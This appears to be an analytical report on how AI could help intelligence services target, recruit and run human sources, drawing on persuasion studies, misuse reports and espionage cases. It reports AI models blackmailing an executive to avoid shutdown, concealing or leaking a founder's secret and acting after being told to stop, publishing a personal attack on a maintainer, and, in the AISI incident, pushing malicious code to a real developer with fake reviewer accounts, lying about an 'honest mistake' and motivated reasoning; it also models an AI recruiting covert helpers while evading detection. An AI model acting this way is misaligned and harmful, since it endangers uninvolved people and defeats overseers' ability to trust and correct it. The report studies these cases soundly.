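Shabibi's investigation also used records from the monitoring group Airwars to compare US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The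 figures are not evidence that AI caused more deaths per strike, but they don't support the claim that it made strikes more careful either.

Most public information about Israel's systems comes from anonymous accounts. Scientific American describes two of them, Lavender and Gospel, as reportedly using AI to generate huge lists of targets for a human operator to approve. In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza, and that Gospel picked out buildings. They said the army had approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its names and found about 90% of them correct. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference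 intelligence.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants even by the army's own standard. The 90% figure also measures precision at one moment, and would fall if the army accepted weaker evidence to get more names. A human operator could in principle catch the errors, but one officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, compared with about three years of full-time work at ten minutes a name.

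## Finding leverage over an individual

Unlike a missile crew, which only needs to know where its target is, a case officer who has the name of the Tarvian army pharmacist also needs to know why the pharmacist might agree to help. The reason could be a need the officer can meet or a secret the officer can threaten to reveal, and either gives the officer leverage.

Recognising leverage over a person means noticing a fact that could change what they choose to do. Someone who has leverage can use it once, to get a single act out of the person, or try to keep them helping for months even though they could go to the police at any time. In experiments, AI models have recognised obvious leverage and tried to use it once. There is very little public evidence on whether any of them could keep a person helping for months.

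### Why people agree to spy

The usual list of motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces its first appearance in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

The pharmacist might have debts (money) or think that Tarvia is wrong to threaten its neighbour (ideology). The pharmacist might have stolen morphine from the army and dread anyone finding out (compromise), or be bitter that a less able colleague got a promotion (ego). An officer treats each as a hypothesis and looks for evidence. None predicts much on its own. Many people have debts and almost none of them would betray their country, so a list of indebted pharmacists would be mostly false alarms.

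In his 2013 article, Burkett proposed an alternative called RASCLS, based on six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- Reciprocation: people feel they should return a favour.
- Authority: people defer to someone who seems to be an expert or in charge.
- Scarcity: people want an opportunity more if it may soon disappear.
- Commitment and consistency: people who have agreed to something small tend to act in line with it later.
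- Liking: people agree more readily to requests from someone they like.
- Social proof: people take what others do as a guide to what they should do.

Burkett argues that recruiters must use what researchers have learned about motivation and influence since the early 1980s. MICE (money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego) describes what a person already wants or fears. RASCLS (reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof) describes how an officer can affect the person's choice, and it does not include coercion. An officer could therefore use both.

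### Which motives turn up in real cases

Much of the public evidence on spies' motives comes from a US Defense Department research centre that collects cases of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 1947 to 2015.

An earlier government summary of such cases ranks money first among motives. Yet almost half of the spies received no money, because they were caught early or had other motives, and only ten received $100,000 or more. Disgruntlement and revenge were far more common among volunteers than among recruits. Those recruited by friends or relatives mostly wanted to please them. Recruitment by coercion was rare.

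Ideology became much less common as a motive after the 1940s, but Herbig's 2008 edition found that recent spies were more likely to act from divided loyalties, typically because they had ties to another country. Even so, the study found that 65% of American spies were native-born (Secrecy News, 2008). Washingtonian's *The Evolving Motives of American Spies* describes recent spies as better educated and more idealistic than those of the Cold War. According to the 2008 edition, two-thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered, and 80% had received no payment.

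MICE fits these cases only loosely. Divided loyalty can be classed as ideology and resentment as ego, but a man who copies documents to please his brother fits none of the four categories. His case fits "liking" in RASCLS fairly well. The data can't properly test RASCLS, though, because it mostly records why people spied and not what recruiters did to persuade them, which for volunteers may have been nothing.

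The rarity of coercion is also hard to interpret, because the cases cover only Americans whom the authorities identified as spies. Someone who reported a threat straight to a security officer never became a spy, so that case is missing from the list. Foreign services may therefore have tried coercion fairly often and failed, which would still count against it as a method.

### Why threats make poor sources

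Case officers generally regard coerced sources as bad ones, probably because of the sources' incentives. A source who gets money or friendship from the relationship loses something when it ends, but a blackmailed source would be glad to see it end. The blackmailed source therefore has good reason to hand over as little as possible, invent the rest, or confess and help the authorities trap the officer. The officer often can't tell which is happening. Carrying out the threat doesn't help, because it removes the source's reason to obey and may expose the officer.

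Time makes this worse. Suppose that a blackmailed pharmacist has a 5% chance each month of going to Tarvia's security service, while a willing one has a 0.5% chance. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that a source has not gone to the authorities after n months is:

chance of staying silent = (1 − monthly chance of reporting)ⁿ

The chance of staying silent for a year is 54% for the blackmailed pharmacist and 94% for the willing one. If a service has ten sources who decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent for the year is about 0.2% if they are blackmailed and 55% if they are willing. The true figure for blackmail would probably be lower, since one confession could lead investigators to the others. An AI system trying to recruit many human helpers without being discovered would have the same problem.

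Some coerced sources keep spying for years. In the mid-1950s the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. He passed naval secrets to the Soviets until his arrest in 1962. The blackmail worked for so long partly because, under British law, confessing was about as dangerous for him as being exposed. The KGB also paid him. A government can make such blackmail less effective by treating people leniently when they report a threat early.

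### A model with an executive's secret

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that gave 16 models from several developers a secret they could use as leverage over someone. Each model worked as an email assistant at an invented company, where its main goal was to promote American industry. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. The model could send emails, and nobody told it to threaten anyone.

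In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The researchers adapted the scenario for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had misunderstood the original, and these models then attempted blackmail in 9% and 1% of runs.

These rates are good evidence that the models could use leverage once, at least to make a threat. They are weaker evidence that the models could recognise it, because the affair and the shutdown appeared in a small set of emails and the connection was hard to miss. A targeting officer has to notice one useful fact among thousands of dull ones. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could keep leverage over someone. Johnson was fictional, and nobody simulated the days after the threat, when he might have told his wife and had the model shut down anyway.

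The main objection is that the scenario left the model few options. Anthropic acknowledged deliberately limiting them so that the model had little choice but to fail or do harm. It had also put the important facts close together, much as a writer does to make readers expect something.

However, the model could always have done nothing and accepted the shutdown. Models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, so they had not simply overlooked the problem. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. That counts against the idea that it was playing along with an obvious story, although what a model writes about its beliefs may be unreliable.

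The objection is a good reason not to treat the 96% figure as a forecast of how an email assistant would behave in an ordinary office. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that these models would sometimes make threats under pressure, because human blackmailers often feel cornered too.

### Later models and other secrets

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail test. However, the scenario is now famous, so a newer model may behave well partly because it recognises the test.

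Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, a fictional founder called Marcus is closing a startup and has secretly paid himself $35,000 of its money. GPT-5.5, working on his laptop, found a record of the payment. In one run, it helped him hide the payment by removing it from a spreadsheet when he asked. In another, it refused to send investors the misleading total. In a third, it told the company's lawyer, then warned the investors while Marcus was away, although he had told it to stop taking actions.

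Across these three runs, GPT-5.5 held much the same secret and variously concealed it, declined to help, or revealed it, but never demanded anything from Marcus. The model could evidently recognise that the payment was damaging, but it had much less reason to bargain than the models in the Johnson scenario because Marcus wasn't about to shut it down. The researchers also deliberately searched for interesting failures, so these runs show what the model can do but not how often it would do it.

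Outside the laboratory, an autonomous AI agent known as MJ Rathbun tried to coerce a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Lynch and colleagues describe how, after he rejected its code change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was a clumsy, one-time attempt to use leverage. Threatening to publish something usually gives more leverage than publishing it, because the target can still prevent the harm by giving in.

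### Fake approval for malicious code

In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on another maintainer during a test of models' hacking skills at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

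In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then inferred that the target system was downloading software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and looked for a project it could use to get in. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test, submitted a change containing malicious code, and emailed the developer to urge approval.

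An outside programmer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to put the malicious code back. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also created fake accounts, using one to claim it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and another to thank the first for its independent review. The maintainer still refused the change. The episode lasted 34.5 hours and ended only when Mythos 5 reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

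Mythos 5 had no damaging secret about the maintainer, so this pressure differed from the threat to Johnson. The fake reviews were what Burkett calls social proof. They are evidence about whether a model will try to deceive a real person into a single act, and Mythos 5 clearly did try. The attempt failed because people checked the code for themselves. Mythos 5 persisted, but that does not count as keeping a hold over the maintainer, who never agreed to anything.

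In the same incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. This is more relevant to long operations, in which a human intelligence service also needs to pass work from one officer to the next, although a frightened source's trust is much harder to transfer than an account.

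This test can also be criticised for giving the agents few options. A mistake in some of the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks may push models towards transgressive methods. But in some runs the agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them to deceive people or specifically forbidden it.

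### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. AISI's researchers wanted to know whether better information would have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how they restarted the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Other software simulated the internet in the restarted run, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

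With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when the researchers asked it separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it went on to prepare or make the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25 runs. An outright prohibition therefore worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop.

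Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also often continued when they would acknowledge the harm if asked, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The size of this gap between what models acknowledged and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original run, and Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

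When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. For example, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task.

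This kind of error would endanger the target, but it would also make it harder for a system to keep a hold over him. A real maintainer can warn GitHub or call the police, and a system that had concluded he was a character in an exercise would be less likely to prepare for that.

The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour went beyond this one incident. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, and what reason it mainly gave when it held back:

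| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
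| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply if the attack were easy, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly described obstacles that a more capable model might overcome. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because it often ran out of room before the scenario ended. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

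According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped the newer Claude models do better. AISI, however, can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test. The newer models considered that they might be in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

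## Persuading a person to become a source

A case officer who knows why the Tarvian army pharmacist might help still has to get the pharmacist to agree. According to Mulligan, an officer must persuade a target to meet, then to become a source, and then to keep supplying secrets. In recent experiments, AI has persuaded strangers by text better than expert humans. But the requests in those experiments were much smaller than treason. Anthropic caught people using its models in two real recruitment operations and reports no confirmed recruits.

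### From first contact to agreement

The officer first has to interest the pharmacist, because someone with no reason to reply will stop replying. The reason might be a shared profession, paid consulting work or just good company.

Trust takes longer to develop than liking. The pharmacist may enjoy the officer's company for months without believing that the officer would protect a dangerous secret or honor a promise that had become hard to keep.

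Meanwhile the favours grow. The pharmacist might start by giving an opinion on a published article, and later explain something that is neither secret nor public. Each favour makes the next seem more normal, an example of what Burkett calls commitment and consistency. The officer also learns whether the pharmacist does what they promise and can keep quiet about it.

Finally, the pharmacist has to accept the risk knowingly. *The Digital Case Officer*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project think tank in September 2025, says that ethical services generally make sure their sources understand the dangers and are willing and able to bear them. This is also practical, because a source who doesn't know the work is dangerous won't be careful. A swindler, by contrast, succeeds only while the victim doesn't understand the risk. Most experiments on AI persuasion are closer to the swindler's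 task than to the case officer's, or involve no risk at all.

### The argument over trust

SCSP says AI could develop hundreds of potential sources at once, which no human officer could do, but its report also says an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to make someone betray their country. It quotes a 2023 speech in which Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said the bond that lets one person confide in another remains "stubbornly human".

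These claims are hard to reconcile, especially as the report also describes a hypothetical AI that makes friendly small talk for months until it has won a target's trust. SCSP's answer is to divide the work between AI and case officers. In its fictional example, set in 2028, an AI system notices a discontented government researcher and chats with them on a technical message board for about a week. A case officer then takes over and arranges to meet the researcher in person.

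A language model wrote this story. SCSP based its conclusions on workshops and published sources, and did not test such a system. The AI in the story also does much less than the report's summary suggests. It gets the researcher interested, but the officer builds most of the trust.

Mulligan doubts that persuasion is a distinctively human skill. He writes that the best models already rival people at it in "specific, bounded settings", citing experiments rather than espionage cases. He would start by having officers consult a secure model as they would a colleague, to prepare for a meeting and think through likely objections. He doesn't claim that a model could recruit someone on its own.

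Moore and Mulligan could both be right. Moore was describing a bond between two people, but a recruiter needs only the target to feel it. Researchers have partly tested whether AI can produce that feeling.

Mulligan also explains why AI persuasion might undermine itself. A persuasive message combines some evidence about what is true with wording chosen only because it works on the reader. As software gets better at choosing the wording, readers have reason to give the whole message less weight and to rely more on people they meet face to face. There is little sign so far that they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

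### Experiments with strangers

Early comparisons of AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the published studies and found almost no average difference between the two (g = 0.02, where 0 means none). But the results depended heavily on the model, the conversation's setup and its topic, so the average is a poor guide to what the best system can do.

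In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, AI was more likely than human persuaders to increase people's agreement in conversation, but nobody had paid the humans to succeed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. In a live chat, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz takers chose that answer.

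Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. Claude's deception misled quiz takers on roughly another 15 questions in every 100, about twice as many as the humans' deception did.

For a case officer, the more interesting result is that Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank over the ten questions, starting at about 13 percentage points and falling by about one point with each question. After quiz takers had caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer, meaning they remained at least 80% sure of the right one, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Catching a human persuader doing the same made almost no difference to how often they followed that person.

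A case officer may lie about their name, employer and purpose for months, so a penalty like this could easily outweigh a good start. But ten quiz questions are weak evidence of how a lie would affect a friendship. Liu and colleagues had also told everyone that the other party might be an AI and might not be helpful. A wrong answer cost a quiz taker only a little money, while a source may risk prison.

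### What makes a model persuasive

Mulligan sees promise in microtargeting, which means choosing what to say to a person based on what is known about their beliefs and personality. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

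Giving the models information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points to the change in opinion. Telling the models to use facts and evidence helped much more. Models given that instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

Two techniques that resemble a case officer's approach, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

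This is weak evidence against the idea that a detailed file would make an AI irresistible. The personal information was far less detailed than a case file on someone's debts and grievances. People can also form a view on immigration policy, for example, without thinking much about their own lives, whereas the pharmacist's decision depends on family, career and fears.

The same researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. AI companies therefore can't keep this level of persuasion from an intelligence service just by controlling access to their best models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This might not matter in a nine-minute chat,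 but it would matter to a source who later checked what the officer had promised.

### AI against professional persuaders

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Each persuader exchanged messages with a member of the public, and the researchers measured that person's opinion before and after.

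| Compared with | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost, but the AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length.

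Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The AI's lead seems to come mostly from the number of factual claims it could make with longer, faster replies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

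That advantage would be hard to use in recruitment. An AI posing as a fellow pharmacist would give itself away if it answered a remark about work with 300 words of statistics in under a second. If it wrote at human speed, it would be about as persuasive as a world-class debater, but it could still hold hundreds of conversations at once.

But a recruiter needs people to act, and an AI that changes opinions may not change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested behaviour separately, using real money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared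 with a chat on an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus does at least cost the participant money, but it is legal, admirable and quick. The effects also faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

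A case officer would not rely on one conversation, so it matters less that the effect fades. But because it fades, an AI recruiter would have to keep talking to the target, and in the quiz experiment AI's advantage shrank with repeated contact.

### A week of friendly messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to a case officer's work. It studies romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend people online for weeks or months and then talk them into fake investments.

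In the experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, believing that both were human. One was human, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that sent short messages, made occasional typos and waited before replying. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with roughly ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners with roughly four (18%).

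The volunteers also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance). The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The AI's lead in reliability, which a source would need most from a case officer, was not statistically significant.

Some of the gap may have come from the experiment's design. The human partners came from a university and had six hours' training, so they had much less practice than real scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred one. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the experiment could not show whether the AI would have kept a stranger's interest.

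The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described it as a very good listener. Constant attentiveness is an advantage in developing a source, and a human officer with ten other people to look after can't match it. When the AI made mistakes that might have exposed it, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, an ordinary excuse about being forgetful was enough.

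Installing a free app is very far from spying, and Gressel and colleagues warn against using the 46% figure to predict financial losses. Still, real scam victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a relationship conducted by text can lead people to make terrible decisions. But these victims think they are getting rich, whereas the pharmacist would have to agree to spy knowing that the likely punishment was prison or worse.

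The criminals don't seem to trust AI with the final request. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in the scam business, most of them victims of trafficking. In one operation they examined, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and building trust, which the researchers think AI could largely take over. But the insiders said senior staff always handled the last stage, because it required improvisation and a careful reading of emotions, and a mistake could waste weeks of work. SCSP proposes much the same division between AI and case officers. The interviews ended in 2025, so the criminals may have changed their minds since then as models improved.

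### Two operations in the field

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes GTG-14010, an operation that tried to recruit people in Syria. The user worked in Chinese, spoke no Arabic and wanted information about Uyghurs who had joined the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from western China, and the Chinese government regards their army units as terrorists.

Claude built profiles from messages in more than 100 WhatsApp groups and assessed how approachable people with possible access to the units might be. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the user's cover was convincing. The user offered people money for reports on the units. Claude refused some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

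Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. It suspects the results were meant for a case officer. There were replies to translate, so the operation had at least interested some people. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone took the money, supplied information or agreed to do so.

In this case AI mostly did the work of an interpreter and some of the work of a targeting officer, while a human decided whom to pursue and why. That is still a considerable change, because the user could not otherwise have held these conversations.

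In the other operation, GTG-84006, the users exploited people's existing trust in a real activist instead of building their own. Anthropic links the users to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The users copied the activist's Telegram account, had an AI agent study about 8,400 of his posts, and told the agent that it was now him. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that AI was involved. The impersonation accounts also sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 people at once.

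In its title for the case, Anthropic says the operation was meant to recruit inside Iran, but it identifies no recruits and doesn't say what the users wanted the contacts to do. Even if Moore is right that only humans can form this kind of bond, an AI may be able to exploit an existing one. However, a contact who speaks to the real activist may discover the impersonation.

The lack of confirmed recruits is only weak evidence that these operations failed, because Anthropic would not see a later meeting or payment, and a successful recruiter would keep quiet. The cases are better evidence that people are trying to use AI this way than of how well it works.

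### Whether scale makes up for a low success rate

Much of SCSP's case is that if an AI can develop hundreds of people at once, even a tiny success rate might produce some sources. But every approach also gives the person approached a chance to report it to the security service.

Suppose that each approach wins a recruit with probability *s*, that the target reports it with probability *r*, and that otherwise nothing happens. If the approaches are independent, then:

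expected recruits before the first report = s ÷ r

The recruiter makes (1 − r) ÷ r approaches, on average, before the first one that someone reports. Each of those approaches wins a recruit with probability s ÷ (1 − r), so the recruiter wins an average of s ÷ r recruits before the first report.

Suppose each approach has a 0.2% chance (*s*) of producing a recruit and a 1% chance (*r*) of being reported (both figures are invented). The recruiter can then expect 0.2 recruits before the first report, and the chance of getting even one is s ÷ (s + r), or about 17%. Neither result depends on the number of approaches. An AI that can make 500 approaches in the time a human takes to make five will reach both its first recruit and its first report sooner.

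In the donation experiment, the AI's effect was about three times as large as the canvassers'. If AI also tripled *s*, to 0.6%, without changing *r*, the expected number of recruits before the first report would rise to 0.6, which is still less than one.

A recruiter could ignore the reports and carry on. With the original numbers, 500 approaches would produce one recruit and five reports on average, and the chance of no reports would be under 1%. Scammers can tolerate this because they may lose only one victim and one account per report. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators.

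Being reported is much worse for an intelligence service, because one report, like one confession by a blackmailed source, can lead investigators to the service's other sources. If an AI system were recruiting helpers for its own aims, a report could also lead its developer to shut it down.

Some of the apparent recruits would be working for the other side. If Tarvia's security service asked one in five of the people who reported an approach to pretend to accept, 0.2% of all approaches would produce a false recruit. The same share would produce a real one, so only half of the people who said yes would be genuine.

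The best argument for scale is that a friendly conversation about pharmacy gives the target little to report, and most of the danger comes with the request to spy. Software may not detect anything wrong either. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations, which stopped before any request for money, through three commercial content filters. The filters flagged some of them, but only because they misclassified innocent remarks.

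An AI could therefore hold hundreds of harmless conversations, and a case officer could ask only the few people who seemed most willing to become sources. Most recent American spies began by volunteering, and AI used in this way would help mainly by finding people who were already close to doing so. It would not need to be good at changing the minds of loyal people. But the selection would have to be very good, because the service could expect at least one recruit before anyone reported the officer only if it picked people who were at least as likely to agree as to report the officer.

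## Running a recruited source

Suppose the Tarvian army pharmacist agrees to help and soon confirms that the field hospitals have surgeons and blood. The case officer's work has barely started, because analysts will have more questions, possibly for years. Throughout that time, the officer has to keep the reports coming and keep the pharmacist out of prison.

AI can already do much of the desk work of running a recruited source. People will also take orders from handlers they have never met, as Russia's recruitment of saboteurs shows. It is much less clear that an AI system could keep up a secret relationship for months, especially with someone who was lying to it.

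### The handler's duties

| Duty | Can it be done remotely? | What AI could do today | What needs a body, money or a legal identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving tasks | Yes | Turn an analyst's question into one the source can answer, and translate it | Delivering any equipment |
| Receiving and checking reports | Mostly | Translate reports and compare them with earlier ones and other evidence | Confirming on the spot that the source has the job they claim |
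| Paying | Yes, in digital currency | Keep accounts and send payments | The money itself, usually an account in somebody's name, and a courier for cash |
| Watching the source's state of mind | Partly | Notice changes in the source's messages and online activity | Seeing how the source looks and behaves |
| Keeping both sides safe | Partly | Give security advice and warn of new risks | Getting the source out of the country |
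| Ending the relationship | Yes, if nobody owes the source anything | Draft the last messages and keep the records | Pensions, resettlement and other promises |

SCSP proposed most of these uses of AI. One of its better ideas is for software to draw on everything headquarters knows while the source is still in contact. An officer with no medical training might not notice that the pharmacist's answer about blood supplies made no sense, and might find out only when an analyst read the report a week later. Software could suggest a follow-up question at once. SCSP would still have a human approve any task that put the source at high risk.

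SCSP also expects AI to adjust payments quickly to match a source's output. This suggestion is more doubtful, because it would reward the pharmacist for inventing something in a month when nothing happened.

The hardest duties to hand over to AI are the ones that matter when a source is in danger. Software could warn the pharmacist that the police had started checking phones at the hospital, but it could not drive the pharmacist to the border, issue a passport or persuade another country to let them stay. An AI working for a government could call on people who do these things, while one acting for itself would have to find and pay them. A source who doubts that anyone would rescue them has less reason to take risks, so this affects the relationship from the start.

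### Saboteurs who never meet their handlers

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used messaging apps to recruit strangers for arson and other sabotage in Europe. Governments there had expelled many of Russia's own people, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026).

One handler called himself "Dios", Spanish for God. In 2024 accounts linked to him advertised on Telegram for people with military experience, offering $1,500 plus a bonus for each operation. Fakti.bg's *How a Cuban dance teacher organized sabotage for Russia* reports that Dios recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in at least four EU countries. The article retells an investigation by the German broadcaster DW and three other news organisations, which used secret court documents.

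One of them was Luis Alfonso Murillo, a former Colombian soldier who wanted to fight for Ukraine because the pay was good. Dios offered him "special tasks" in Europe instead, and arranged his flights, accommodation and transport without meeting him. In July 2024 Dios sent him a satellite photograph of the sites he was to film and set on fire. The Romanian authorities caught Murillo at night near a waste plant, after he had taken his pictures but before he started a fire. He told investigators that he had never intended to start one and did not know whom he was working for.

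Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus?*, a Latvian survey of such cases, describes an Estonian case in which the handler tested a Moldovan man by having him burn down a village shop for Russian military intelligence. The handler then gave him the real target, a restaurant in Tallinn called Slava Ukraina ("Glory to Ukraine"). The man brought along a cousin, who did not know that Russia was involved.

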